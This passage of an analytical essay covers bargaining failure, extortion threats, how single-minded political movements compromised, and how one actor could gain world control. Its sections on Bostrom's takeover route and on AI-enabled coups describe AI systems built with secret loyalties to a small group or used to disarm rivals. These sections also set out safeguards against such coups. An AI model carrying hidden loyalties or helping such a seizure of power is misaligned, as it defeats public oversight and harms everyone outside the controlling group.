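States are in a similar position if attacking first is a big enough advantage. Suppose that A has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war if it strikes first and a 30 per cent chance if B does, and that each side would lose the equivalent of 10 per cent of the prize by fighting. A would then gain by attacking unless a deal gave it at least 70 − 10 = 60 per cent of the prize. B also needs 60 per cent, so although both prefer some deals to war, such as an equal split, they wouldn't both keep any of them. Fearon doubts that the advantage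 is often this large. European leaders in 1914 believed that striking first was an extreme advantage, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that summer. He thinks that such advantages usually narrow the range of stable deals, which makes bluffing more dangerous.

A promise can also fail because the balance of power is about to change. Suppose an old power and a rising one divide 100 units of resources in each of two periods. The old power would have an 80 per cent chance of winning a war in the first period, but only a 20 per cent chance in the second. A war destroys a tenth of the resources in that period and any later one, and the winner takes the rest.

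| | Old power gets | Rising power gets |
|---|---|---|
| War in the first period | 144 | 36 |
| A split of 75 to 25 in both periods | 150 | 50 |
| The most generous peace the rising power would keep | 128 | 72 |

Both would be better off with the 75–25 split than with a war. But in the second period, the rising power will have an 80 per cent chance of winning 90 units, which is worth 72, so it won't settle for 25. The rising power can credibly promise to leave the old power no more than 28. Even if it also hands over all 100 units in the first period, the old power gets only 128, less than the 144 it can expect from fighting immediately, so the old power attacks.

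Under Powell's general condition, bargaining fails in this way if the amount the rising party can secure by force grows by more than war would destroy, assuming future resources count as much as present ones. In the example, that amount rises from 36 to 72, while a war in the first period destroys 20. If the old power's chance of winning fell only to 40 per cent, the amount would rise by 18. The rising power could then credibly leave the old power 46 units in the second period, for a total of 146, which would be just enough to prevent the war.

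This is worrying in a contest for the galaxies, because almost all of the prize lies in the future and the two sides have little to hand over now. If a war would destroy 1 per cent of the prize and both sides had linear values, the same reasoning implies that an expected shift of just over one percentage point in each side's odds of winning would be enough to cause the war.

Fearon stresses that, in this account, the old power attacks because it fears the peace it will otherwise have to accept, not because it fears a later attack. He quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

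A concession can itself cause a shift in power if it gives the other side a source of strength. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights in the war of 1967. Maximisers dividing up matter and energy would often face this problem, since they could use the same resources for weapons or for whatever they value.

Powell also describes a motive for war that doesn't require a shift in power. If each side must arm itself forever to deter the other, a single war that removes the threat may waste fewer resources. For example, a peace in which the two sides spent a fifth of their resources on arms would waste more in the long run than a war that destroyed a tenth of those resources.

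The theory has trouble explaining some important wars. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that in Fearon's and Powell's models a rising state should keep the peace while its power grows. Germany and Japan were weak but rising before the Second World War, but they went to war.

A rising party can also solve the problem by limiting its own growth or handing over some of the sources of its strength. Fearon interprets the territorial "compensation" of classical European diplomacy this way. The joint agent that Critch proposed would work too, if the parties gave it control of their forces before the balance shifted. Forethought suggests that superintelligent AI could make "iron-clad contracts" possible. A contract that bound the rising power would make the 75–25 split available in the example above, and would let parties enforce the result of a lottery. Contracts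 would be harder to enforce between distant star systems than on one planet.

### Threats

Better enforcement would also make threats more credible. In an ordinary trade, each side thinks the other's participation makes the world no worse. Forethought contrasts this with a case where Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can commit to mistreating large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not he complies, he will probably think the world would have been better without her.

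The Nash bargaining rule rewards this behaviour because it measures each party's gain from its fallback. Suppose Alice and Bob have linear values and are dividing 100 units, and each gets nothing if they fail to agree. The rule gives them 50 each. Now suppose Alice can commit to doing something if they fail to agree that Bob considers as bad as losing 60 units, and that does her no harm. His fallback drops to −60, and the rule gives Alice 80 units and Bob 20. If Alice would lose 10 units by carrying out the threat, she gets 75. In general, her share rises by half the difference between the harm to him and the harm to her, so she would get all 100 units if the threat would harm him by 100 and her not at all.

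Threats can produce a very one-sided world without a war and without either party becoming stronger in the ordinary sense. Forethought adds that people with the right moral views may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

Threats don't always work, and those that fail may be carried out. Bob may think that Alice is bluffing, or he may refuse to give in on principle so that others won't try the same thing. Alice may then carry out her threat because she has bound herself in advance or wants people to believe her next time.

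How much this matters depends on how heavily people weigh bad things against good ones. Suppose 99 per cent of resources go to things that supporters of a moral view consider good, and 1 per cent to carrying out threats against that view. If a unit of resources does as much harm in the second use as it does good in the first, the world is still 98 per cent as good as it could be. If it does a hundred times as much harm, the total is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, and the view's supporters would prefer an empty universe. The ratio could be this high because they give special weight to suffering, or because intense suffering takes fewer resources to produce than anything that would make up for it.

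The result can be equally bad on a view that limits how much value good things can add to a world but not how much bad things can subtract. Once a world reaches that limit, further good can't compensate for further harm.

One proposed defence is a surrogate goal. Bob would arrange to care about some harmless event, such as the destruction of a particular metal sphere, as much as he cares about the animals. If Alice found the sphere easier to threaten, she would threaten that instead, and no animal would suffer if she carried out the threat. For this to work, Alice must believe that Bob really cares about the sphere, which requires the same sort of credibility that is missing in other cases. A surrogate goal also would not stop the extortion, since Bob would have as much reason to give in as before.

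The alternative is a binding agreement not to make threats. Forethought doubts that all parties would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would be stable. Someone who expected to gain from threats would have little reason to join unless the others compensated her, and she could ask for about as much as she would have got by threatening them.

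## How have single-minded movements behaved in politics?

Some political movements have organised themselves around one overriding aim. None has been a strict maximiser, because members disagree and aims drift over the decades, but how these movements treated rivals is the closest evidence we have of how a maximiser would behave.

A movement can move towards its rivals because it compromises or because its aims change. Kirshner (2018), in *Compromise and Representative Government*, explains the difference with a couple choosing dinner. One wants pasta and the other wants salad. If the one who wants pasta accepts salad for the sake of agreement, he has compromised. If he remembers that he is worried about carbohydrates and decides that salad is better, he has only changed his mind. The premise that maximisers compromise under divided power is about agents whose values stay fixed, so a movement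 that gradually stops wanting what it set out to get is little evidence for or against it.

### Socialists who needed other people's votes

The early socialist parties of Western Europe wanted to replace capitalism, and nineteenth-century socialists such as Marx expected industry to turn most of the population into workers. In *Paper Stones* (1986), the political scientists Adam Przeworski and John Sprague used censuses and election results from 1900 to 1980 to study what happened instead in Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Norway and Sweden. According to Rennwald and Pontusson's summary in *Paper Stones Revisited*, manual workers made up about half of the Belgian electorate in the early 1920s, but never more than 40 per cent in any of the other six countries.

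A party that appealed only to workers would therefore keep losing. Socialists courted small farmers and later the new middle classes, and they dropped or postponed their more radical plans. They still hardly ever won a majority. Przeworski and Sprague's explanation is that a party that appeals to everybody makes class less important to workers, who may then vote for a party that appeals to their religion or language. So whenever the socialists gained support from other classes, they lost some from workers.

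A hypothetical example shows how this could keep a socialist party from winning a majority. Suppose workers are 40 per cent of voters and the party wins four fifths of them, which gives it 32 per cent of the vote. If it loses one worker for every four votes it gains from other classes, it can reach 50 per cent by gaining 24 points and losing 6. If it loses three workers for every four votes it gains, it would need 72 points from other classes, which is impossible because they make up only 60 per cent of voters.

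In the real data, the losses were smaller in Scandinavia than in Belgium, Finland, France or Germany. Przeworski and Sprague attribute this mainly to trade unions, which kept workers identifying as a class while the party appealed to other voters. But even the most successful parties only occasionally won more than half the vote. For nineteen democracies, Rennwald and Pontusson average the main left-wing party's best result since 1960 with its result at the following election. The highest average is 49.3 per cent, for the Austrian party, which won about 51 per cent in 1979.

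The political scientist Diane Sainsbury objected that *Paper Stones* defines workers too narrowly and estimates their votes from overall election results instead of observing them directly. Rennwald and Pontusson respond with a broader definition of workers and surveys from 40 elections in 16 countries between 2001 and 2015. They find that workers were more likely to desert left-wing parties that attracted few working-class voters, and other voters were more likely to desert parties that attracted mainly workers. This supports the idea of a trade-off, though it can't confirm the estimates for 1900 to 1980.

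The early socialists seem to have compromised in Kirshner's sense. They took part in elections because they saw no other workable way to get socialism, and they accepted reforms while still wanting much more. Przeworski (1980), in *Social Democracy as a Historical Phenomenon*, suggests that taking part in elections may have led them to accept reforms. A party that fights elections may have to seek votes beyond the working class, and may then have to pursue whatever improvements it can get soon, whether or not they bring socialism closer. He cites Rosa Luxemburg, who warned that the movement could lose either its mass support or its final goal, and Robert Michels, who thought that running a large organisation turned militants into bureaucrats with middle-class habits.

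Przeworski told Klemperer in *The fate of social democracy* (2023) that social democrats used to talk about transforming society and had probably lost that language for good. He now thinks their programmes are like those of all the other parties. It is hard to call this a compromise, because it isn't clear what they are still giving up. A maximiser that foresaw this outcome might accept the same deals but take much more care to protect its aims from its own officials.

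### Does taking part make radicals more moderate?

In political science, the inclusion-moderation hypothesis holds that radicals become more moderate when they take part in pluralist politics. *Can Islamists Become Moderates?* (Schwedler 2011) reviews the research on Islamist parties and distinguishes changes in behaviour from changes in belief. The researchers it covers agree that parties adjust their behaviour to take advantage of political openings, but disagree about whether their beliefs also change.

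Schwedler's own comparison covers Jordan and Yemen in the 1990s. Jordan's Islamic Action Front debated at length internally whether Islam could justify pluralist politics. It put its positions to a vote, and the losing side accepted the results. By the middle of the decade it was working routinely with leftists and liberals. Yemen's Islah party had strong incentives to make a similar move after 1994, when its alliance with the ruling party began to break down, but it had no comparable debates and did not change in the same way. But even in Jordan, Janine Clark, whose work Schwedler reviews, found that many Islamists would not discuss an issue with other parties if they thought Islamic law had already settled it, however much they stood to gain.

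Results from Europe are also mixed. Akkerman, de Lange and Rooduijn (2016), in *Avoiding the mainstream*, find that radical right-wing populist parties in office become more mainstream mainly in procedure, and that their policies are soon as radical as before once they return to opposition. *Pariahs or partners?* compares radical right parties that other parties shun with those they are willing to work with. On immigration and integration, the accepted parties did not become more moderate, and after 2000 they were just as radical as the shunned ones. By contrast, Thomeczek, in *Do European left-wing populists in government become more moderate?*, argues from examples in Spain, Greece and Germany that left-wing populists do moderate when they govern.

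These findings count against the hope that participation changes people's minds, but much less against the premise about maximisers. A party that moderates in office and returns to its old programme in opposition is doing roughly what a maximiser would do. But its rivals can see this too, so they may not trust it to stay moderate. In December 1991 the Islamic Salvation Front won the first round of Algeria's parliamentary election, and in January the army cancelled the second round. The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas compares the Front with Belgium's Catholic party a century earlier. He argues that both had moderate leaders, but only the Belgians could convince opponents that they would remain moderate in power, because the Church's hierarchy could discipline the whole movement.

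Schwedler thinks this comparison is unfair because it sets one highly centralised church against an entire religion, and she points out that credibility depends partly on the audience. Still, the Algerian case looks like the commitment problem that Fearon describes between states. A party that compromises only because it is weak gives its opponents a reason to keep it weak. Later events in Turkey will not have reassured them. Steuer notes in *Introduction to the issue* that the governing AKP, once the model for Islamists elsewhere who hoped to win power democratically, has since turned authoritarian.

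### The Benthamites

The circle around Jeremy Bentham in early nineteenth-century Britain was probably the closest thing to an organised party of consequentialists. Bentham judged laws by how much happiness they produced, and he concluded that Parliament needed a secret ballot, annual elections and a vote for almost every man. His allies James Mill and Francis Place still supported the Reform Act of 1832, which provided no secret ballot and left about four in five men in England and Wales without a vote. George Grote, a banker and disciple of Mill, repeatedly proposed the ballot to the House of Commons during the 1830s and lost every time. Parliament adopted it in 1872, the year after he died.

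Edwin Chadwick, Bentham's former secretary, had a similar experience with public health. He wanted strong central control of drains and water supplies, but the Public Health Act of 1848 let a central board impose a local health authority on a town only if the annual death rate was above 23 per 1,000. Elsewhere, a tenth of the ratepayers had to ask for one. Chadwick took a seat on the central board anyway and used the powers he had until his opponents drove him out in 1854.

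The Benthamites are better evidence than the later social democrats because they kept pressing for their remaining demands. Sympathy for their opponents had little influence on their conduct. In May 1832, when it looked as if the Duke of Wellington might form a government and block the Reform Bill, Francis Place helped start a run on the Bank of England by urging people to exchange their banknotes for gold.

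They were also a small group with few seats in Parliament, so we can't tell from these episodes what they would have done with more power. James Mill's career as a senior official of the East India Company gives a hint. He told a parliamentary committee that representative government in India was out of the question. He thought Indians would be happier under good administrators, and the Company did not need their votes.

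### The Bolsheviks and other revolutionaries

The Bolsheviks seized power in Petrograd in November 1917 and allowed the election for a Constituent Assembly to go ahead a few weeks later. They won about 24 per cent of the vote, while the Socialist Revolutionaries, who had a large following among the peasants, won about 40 per cent. The Assembly met on 18 January 1918 and refused to endorse the Bolsheviks' programme. The Bolshevik government dissolved it the next day, and armed guards kept the members out.

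Lenin argued that the results were out of date because the Socialist Revolutionaries had split after drawing up their lists of candidates and their left wing now supported him. He had a point about the lists, but the government never held a new election to find out what voters wanted.

The same party made large concessions to opponents who could hurt it. In March 1918 it signed away Ukraine, Poland and the Baltic lands at Brest-Litovsk because it could not stop the German army. In 1920 Lenin wrote a pamphlet ridiculing communists who rejected compromise on principle. In 1921, after peasant revolts and a mutiny at the Kronstadt naval base, he replaced the seizure of grain with a tax and let peasants sell what was left. Stalin withdrew that concession at the end of the decade, when the state was much stronger.

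Movements that refuse to share power can also keep it for a long time. In *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022), Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way compare autocracies that came out of violent social revolutions with other autocracies since 1900. About 70 per cent of the revolutionary regimes lasted for at least thirty years, compared with about 20 per cent of the others, and on average they lasted nearly three times as long. Levitsky and Way argue that radical policies provoke wars, and that a regime that survives them comes out with united leaders, a loyal army and no organised rivals. Some regimes don't survive, such as the Khmer Rouge, which provoked a war with Vietnam and lost control of Cambodia less than four years after taking power.

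The comparison includes only movements that took power, so it leaves out those that rejected every compromise and stayed tiny. The figures are therefore some evidence of what a movement can gain by crushing its rivals once it is able to, but not of whether a weak movement should refuse to compromise.

### Would individuals accept a deal?

Leaders make these bargains, but their followers may not approve. Kirshner gives the example of F. W. de Klerk, who negotiated an end to apartheid although many white South Africans had no respect for their black fellow citizens. Experiments on individuals can show whether ordinary supporters resist compromise, although the stakes in them are much lower.

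In *No Compromise* (2017), Timothy Ryan found that Americans who connected their view on a political issue with their basic sense of right and wrong were more opposed to compromise on it, more critical of politicians who compromised, and more willing to give up material gains. The pattern was the same for economic issues as for social ones such as abortion.

People seem much more open to the moral trades that Ord proposed. In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, Pelc reports two survey experiments with about 4,300 Americans in 2024. In one, 2,244 people imagined that they were about to give $100 to a cause while someone else gave $100 to the opposing one. Pelc asked whether they would agree that both should give the money to a charity, such as a children's hospital, instead. When the causes were Democratic and Republican, 86 per cent accepted, compared with 73 per cent when they were pro-choice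 and pro-life.

Pelc then tried to make the deal less attractive. He ran the second experiment in the last days of the presidential campaign, left out everyone who wasn't a Democrat or a Republican, and replaced the choice of charities with the upkeep of public parks. Just over 83 per cent still accepted. Strong partisans accepted less often than moderate ones (78 per cent against 88), but how partisan the person on the other side was made almost no difference.

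When Pelc asked the first group for their main concern about the deal, more people chose distrust of Taylor than any other listed objection. In the partisan version, 305 of 1,122 people chose distrust, while only 44 said that they would be betraying their beliefs. In the abortion version, 140 said that they would be betraying their beliefs.

Pelc's results conflict with Ryan's less than they appear to. A compromise on abortion law gives the other side part of what it wants, whereas Pelc's deal leaves the balance between the two sides roughly where it was and adds $200 for a hospital. In both studies, people with stronger convictions were less willing to make a deal. The money in Pelc's study was also imaginary, so being generous with it cost nothing, and survey respondents are not the people who run movements.

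No study seems to have directly tested whether people who reason about consequences compromise more readily than people who reason about rules and duties. Pelc comes closest. He scored people on consequentialist reasoning by asking how far they agreed with statements such as that it is permissible to sacrifice one person to save many more. In his first experiment, the link between consequentialist reasoning and openness to moral trade reached only the 10 per cent level of significance, and in the second it disappeared. These results are weaker than the claim in his introduction that consequentialists were significantly more open to moral trade.

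Another result supports the same conclusion, though not decisively. Before offering the deal in the first experiment, Pelc told half of the participants how members of Congress trade votes. He expected this to make moral trade seem normal, but it made people less willing to accept the deal, perhaps because it reminded them of their reluctance to bargain over sacred values. The effect was clear among people who leaned towards duty-based ethics. Among consequentialists, the estimated effect was close to zero, but too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction.

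Even a strong link would tell us little about maximisers. Someone can agree that it is right to sacrifice one person for many without ranking whole worlds by how much happiness they contain. Being willing to make deals is also different from being willing to keep them, and Ord thinks consequentialists have the most trouble with keeping them.

### What separates the cases

The Benthamites and the Bolsheviks both judged political methods by their results, but the Benthamites spent decades accepting fractions of what they wanted, while the Bolsheviks closed the Constituent Assembly after one day. The most obvious difference between them is that the Benthamites could pass nothing without the votes of people who disagreed with them, whereas the Bolsheviks had enough soldiers in the capital to ignore the Assembly. Movements generally compromised when they couldn't win alone, and several stopped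 compromising when they could win without help.

This generalisation rests on few cases, and Islah doesn't fit the first half of it very well. Norway's Labour Party is a more interesting exception because it challenges the second half. Labour joined the Communist International in 1919 and left in 1923. From 1945 to 1961 it held a majority in parliament and governed alone. It could have passed any ordinary law, yet it kept free elections and left most businesses in private hands.

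Part of the explanation is that a majority in parliament gave Norwegian Labour much less freedom than the Bolsheviks had. Labour could win parliamentary votes without its rivals, but it needed their cooperation to run the country. It faced an election every four years, never won half of the popular vote, and needed private companies to keep investing. Przeworski described the wider European arrangement to Klemperer as a class compromise, in which unions limited their wage demands, socialist governments limited taxes, and business owners accepted both.

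Labour also held back partly because its aims had changed. It had given up on revolution well before 1945, and most of its leaders probably would not have wanted a one-party state even if they could have had one. If Labour compromised because it needed other people's votes and investment, a movement that kept its original aims and no longer needed either would stop compromising. But if Labour compromised because its aims had changed, we can't infer anything from its restraint about a maximiser, whose aims would not have changed.

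On either explanation, the historical evidence for the second premise of the political argument depends on the first. Single-minded movements have often compromised with rivals they needed, but these cases give little reason to expect them to keep doing so once power is no longer divided. Kirshner similarly doubts that democracies rest on politicians' willingness to compromise. He argues that a democracy that depended on it would probably not last long, and that since many democracies are stable, something firmer must sustain them. The movements discussed here usually compromised because they could not do without other people's votes, money or soldiers.

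## How could one actor gain control over the world?

If single-minded movements compromise mainly because they need other people, it matters whether anyone could stop needing other people. No state has yet reached that point. The British Empire was the largest in history, but at its height it covered only about a quarter of the world's land, and it always had powerful rivals.

### The balance of power

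The best-known explanation for this is balance-of-power theory. In the political scientist Kenneth Waltz's 1979 version, states have no authority above them and care most about surviving. When one state grows strong enough to threaten the others, the others arm themselves, form alliances against it and copy whatever made it strong. The theory doesn't require any of them to value a balance for its own sake. It fits modern Europe well, since coalitions defeated Louis XIV, Napoleon and, twice, Germany.

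In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) tested the theory on other places and periods. Specialists wrote eight case studies, including two on Rome, that together cover more than 2,000 years. They asked whether states threatened by a rising power tried to balance against it, and whether those efforts explained the outcome.

| State system | What happened |
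|---|---|
| Middle East, about 900 to 600 BC | Assyria dominated the region until a coalition destroyed it |
| Greece and Persia, fifth century BC | Persia failed to conquer mainland Greece |
| India, about 600 to 232 BC | The Maurya empire came to rule most of the subcontinent |
| China, up to 221 BC | The state of Qin conquered all its rivals |
| Mediterranean, third and second centuries BC | Rome defeated every power that could match it |
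| Mexico and the Andes, from about 1400 | The Aztecs and the Incas dominated their regions until the Spanish came |
| East Asia, 1300 to 1900 | China was usually the leading power, mostly without conquering its neighbours |

Only the Greeks clearly held out, and the Persian Empire already ruled most of the land from Egypt to the Indus when it failed to conquer them. Wohlforth and colleagues concluded that one state often comes to dominate a system, and that when none does, balancing by other states is seldom the main reason.

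These cases aren't a random sample, and several are famous because an empire won, so we can't use them to estimate how often balances of power break down. But they do refute the idea that state systems always return to balance. In *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a review of four books for *World Politics*, Daniel Nexon wrote that the evidence contradicts the stronger versions of the theory, although a weak version might hold.

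Balancing often failed because resisting a conqueror takes soldiers and money, and each threatened state would rather leave it to the others. China is the clearest example. Its rival states had fought and allied with one another for centuries, and several times they formed leagues against Qin. According to the political scientist Victoria Hui's case study of China, *The Triumph of Domination in the Ancient Chinese System* (2007), Qin reformed its army and taxes more thoroughly than its rivals did, and broke up their leagues with bribes, threats and separate deals. It then conquered the last six rival states in about ten years.

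Wohlforth and colleagues found that domination was likely when the conqueror could govern the land it took and use its resources, and when no new great power could enter the system from outside. To see why the first condition matters, suppose a conqueror has 40 units of strength and each of its four rivals has 15. Together the rivals can stop it. But if it defeats one while the others hesitate, and can use everything it has taken, it has 55 units against their 45. If it needs all 15 captured units to hold the new province, it has only 40 left to fight with, and the remaining rivals can still stop it.

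The second condition now holds for the whole planet, because a state that dominated the Earth could not be surprised by an unknown rival from across the ocean, as the Aztecs were. The first condition may also become easier to meet. Bostrom lists better surveillance, including reliable lie detection, among the technologies that could help a singleton form, and cheap surveillance would lower the cost of governing conquered territory. Nuclear weapons make the first condition harder to meet, since even a small nuclear state can do an invader far more damage than its territory is worth.

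Western Europe is the main exception to the pattern of empires defeating their rivals. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel estimates that about four fifths of Europe's people lived under Roman rule at the empire's height. No later state came close to that share for more than a few years. He argues that the kings who succeeded Rome gave land to their warriors and lost the ability to tax, so nobody could pay for an army large enough to reunite the continent. Mountains and peninsulas also divided Europe, and most of it lay far from the steppe, whose horsemen repeatedly conquered China or drove its rulers to build large states in defence.

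If Scheidel is right, Europe stayed divided largely because its rulers were poor and its geography made it hard to unite. Europe is therefore weak evidence for a general law that rivals will always combine in time to stop a conqueror. Its history also shows that power can stay divided for well over a thousand years.

### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 until August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, but it did not try to rule the world. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority and stopped any great power from vetoing punishment for violations. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. Some people in the West, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, thought the United States should threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept international control, but the American government never made that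 threat.

One explanation is that the nuclear monopoly was much less useful than it sounds. The United States had about nine atomic bombs in the middle of 1946 and about fifty in the middle of 1948. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon concluded that a planned attack on seventy Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would neither force a surrender by itself nor stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

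Another reason is that American leaders and voters did not want to conquer anyone. Bostrom considers this case in *Superintelligence* (2014) and doubts that a powerful AI would show the same restraint. Human leaders dislike large gambles, follow moral rules that don't tell them to maximise anything, and depend on organisations whose members may refuse to cooperate.

If the United States could not have won outright, its monopoly was never a decisive strategic advantage, and the case is not evidence of what the holder of a real one would do. If it could have won and chose not to, the case is one example of restraint, by a democracy that had just finished a world war. The Harmon report supports the first explanation, at least until the last year of the monopoly.

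The monopoly also ended sooner than Americans expected. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. The Soviet Union, with help from spies in the American project, tested one the following month.

### Voluntary federation

States might also give up their independence by agreement. Wendt (2003) argues in *Why a World State is Inevitable* that states will eventually create a world state, which would hold a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. He guesses that this will take 100 to 200 years, though his argument doesn't depend on the date.

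The argument combines the desire for recognition with the pressure of military competition. Wendt, following Hegel, thinks that people need others to acknowledge them as independent subjects with rights, and that they want the same for the groups they belong to. A strong party can demand recognition without giving any back, but those it excludes will resist when they can, and holding them down takes a lot of resources. As long as states have no authority above them, they also compete to build better weapons, which makes seeking recognition by force more and more destructive.

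Wendt describes five stages. In the first, states recognise no rights in one another and any of them may try to conquer the rest. In the second, they accept each other's sovereignty, as European states did in 1648, but still fight limited wars. In the third, a world society, they settle disputes peacefully and recognise one another's citizens too. In the fourth, they defend each other against aggressors, and in the fifth, they hand that task to a common authority. Each stage solves a problem that made the one before it unstable. Wendt allows that the world could skip stages or move backwards, and claims only that it won't settle permanently at any stage before the fifth.

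Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, rejects Wendt's claim that a world state is inevitable because it neglects human choice while relying on it. States reach the next stage only if people respond to the dangers of the present one by recognising each other, and they could build more weapons instead. Showing that an arrangement is unstable doesn't show what will replace it. A war destructive enough to convince everyone that they need a world state might leave nobody able to build one.

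A more practical objection is that no outside threat would push states to form a world federation. The political scientist William Riker argued in the 1960s that independent states form federations mainly when they face a military threat from outside or see a chance to expand, and the American and Swiss federations fit this fairly well. The strongest states would also be giving up the most, and once they had surrendered their forces, they could not easily take them back if the new authority treated them badly.

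A shared danger might unite states as a common enemy would. Bostrom points out that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars, and suggests that another catastrophe could speed up political integration. However, a world federation would be a dominant actor in the sense used here only if it could overrule its strongest members. The founders of the United Nations deliberately withheld that power by letting each of the five permanent members of the Security Council veto action against itself.

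### Conquest after a technological lead

Bostrom's best-known route is faster. The first group to build an AI that is much better than people at research could use it to design weapons and defences that nobody else understands. The group might then disarm its rivals before they caught up. This requires a lead too large for rivals to close in time, and a willingness to use it. Bostrom thinks the speed of the transition matters a great deal, because if an AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or weeks, probably no other project will be at the same stage.

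Paul Christiano expects a slower transition. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He reasons that before anyone builds an AI capable of overpowering the world, many people will have built slightly weaker ones and put them to use. A project with the best AI would therefore face opponents with AI nearly as good, rather than the world as it is now.

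The economist Robin Hanson argued in a 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky that progress comes from a very large number of small innovations, which people sell, copy and steal. The first farmers and the first industrialists gained a lot, but their new ways of living spread to others. Hanson sees little reason to expect one team's AI to outgrow an entire economy of competitors who trade with each other.

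Daniel Kokotajlo replied to this kind of optimism in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). His main point is that a lead of a fixed length becomes more valuable as progress speeds up, even without a sudden jump. Suppose one country is a year ahead of another with the same military budget. If technology doubles the strength that a given budget can buy every 20 years, the leading country is about 3.5 per cent stronger. If the doubling time falls to a year, the leading country is twice as strong. If it falls to a month, the leading country is 4,096 times as strong.

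The size of the leader's advantage depends on whether the follower would still be a year behind as growth speeds up. Some delays, such as the time it takes to build factories or wait for a spy to report, might last nearly as long in a fast-moving world as they do now. Other delays would shrink. If the follower's own AI speeds up its research as much as the leader's does, the follower may always be one doubling behind, however short the doublings become, and the leader would then never be more than twice as strong. Christiano and Hanson rely on something like this second case, and Kokotajlo relies on the first.

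### Seizing a state from within

A small group could also use a coup to take control of a state that is already powerful. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded. Most took place in fairly poor countries with weak institutions, and the plotters always needed help. In August 1991 senior Soviet officials declared that they had taken power, but the special forces they relied on would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

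In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that if advanced AI systems did most of the work of soldiers and officials, whoever controlled the systems would no longer need those people's consent. They describe three dangers. A head of government might openly arrange for the systems to obey him personally. Someone involved in building the systems might give them a secret loyalty. Or a few people at a company or in a government might have sole access to AI that was much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion and hacking.

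The group would need a state that had already handed over much of its security or administration to AI. Armed forces tend to adopt new systems slowly and test them for years, which gives legislators, courts and rival agencies time to object. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend using that time to ensure that official AI systems refuse illegal orders, that independent experts check them for hidden loyalties, and that no small group has exclusive access to the best systems. These measures would work only if governments adopted them before the systems became essential, and a leader who wanted personal control would have reason to delay them.

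A successful coup gives the group control of one country, so it would lead to control of the world only if that country was already far ahead of others or could pull ahead afterwards.

### Outgrowing everyone else

A country could in principle become dominant without attacking anyone, by growing until the rest of the world hardly mattered. Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) examines this possibility and presents its conclusions as tentative.

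A country growing at ordinary rates would take a long time to dominate the world economy. The United States produces about 25 per cent of world output, so its economy is one third the size of all the others combined. To produce 99 per cent, it would have to be 99 times their combined size, so its relative size would have to increase 297-fold. If its continuous growth rate is higher than theirs by g, its relative size grows by a factor of e^(g × t) in t years, so it would need ln(297)/g years.

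| Advantage in growth | Years to 50% of world output | Years to 90% | Years to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percentage points a year | 55 | 165 | 285 |
| 10 percentage points a year | 11 | 33 | 57 |
| Relative size doubles every year | 1.6 | 4.8 | 8.2 |

No large economy has kept up a 10-point growth advantage for close to 57 years. From 1980 to 2010 China grew by roughly 10 per cent a year while the world grew by about 3.5 per cent, which multiplied China's size relative to the rest of the world by six or seven. Multiplying it by 297 would take about three such periods in a row. China was also catching up with countries that had already invented most of what it needed, an advantage that a leading economy wouldn't have.

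Growth could be faster if AI and robots did nearly all the work. A country could then turn its output into more AI and robots, which would produce more output, and its growth rate would rise as it grew. Forethought notes that most economists don't expect this much acceleration, but thinks the argument is good.

In its model, an economy that starts at size Y₀ reaches Y₀/(1 − kY₀t) after t years, where k is a constant. Its growth rate is k times its current size, so larger economies grow faster. Suppose a country starts with 60 per cent of world output and grows at 3 per cent a year, while the rest of the world has 40 per cent and grows at 2 per cent. The country has 69 per cent after 20 years and 86 per cent after 30. It reaches 99 per cent early in the 34th year, but by then its economy is doubling about every six weeks. The formula can't hold indefinitely, since it predicts infinite output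 a few weeks after that. Forethought thinks doubling times of weeks may be physically possible. But if growth levelled off at, say, 30 per cent a year, as it well might, the country would have only about 86 per cent of world output when that happened.

Trade makes it harder for a leading country to outgrow the rest of the world. If all the other countries form a trading bloc, the bloc grows like one large economy, so a country with 25 per cent of world output would fall behind the bloc with 75 per cent. The leader must therefore start with more than half. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that share, because Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise relative to other countries would bring the American share to around 70 per cent. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

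No country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on suppliers in several countries, and a sudden break in trade would be very costly. But if the break cut every country's output by two thirds, a country that had produced more than half of the world's output would still produce more than half. That country might use its lead to negotiate trade terms that kept it ahead, or it might gradually reduce its dependence on trade.

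Davidson finds the spread of technology a more convincing objection. Countries that are behind can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. He expects American AI companies to compete to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's factories, raw materials and workers are outside the United States. Foreign firms would then build many of the robots that the AI designed, and many of the next generation too. To stop this, a government would have to block sales that made its own citizens richer. Davidson thinks the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to block such sales. He considers the most likely example to be a group of allies extending the present export controls on chips, but he also mentions a small group that had seized the state and could override commercial interests.

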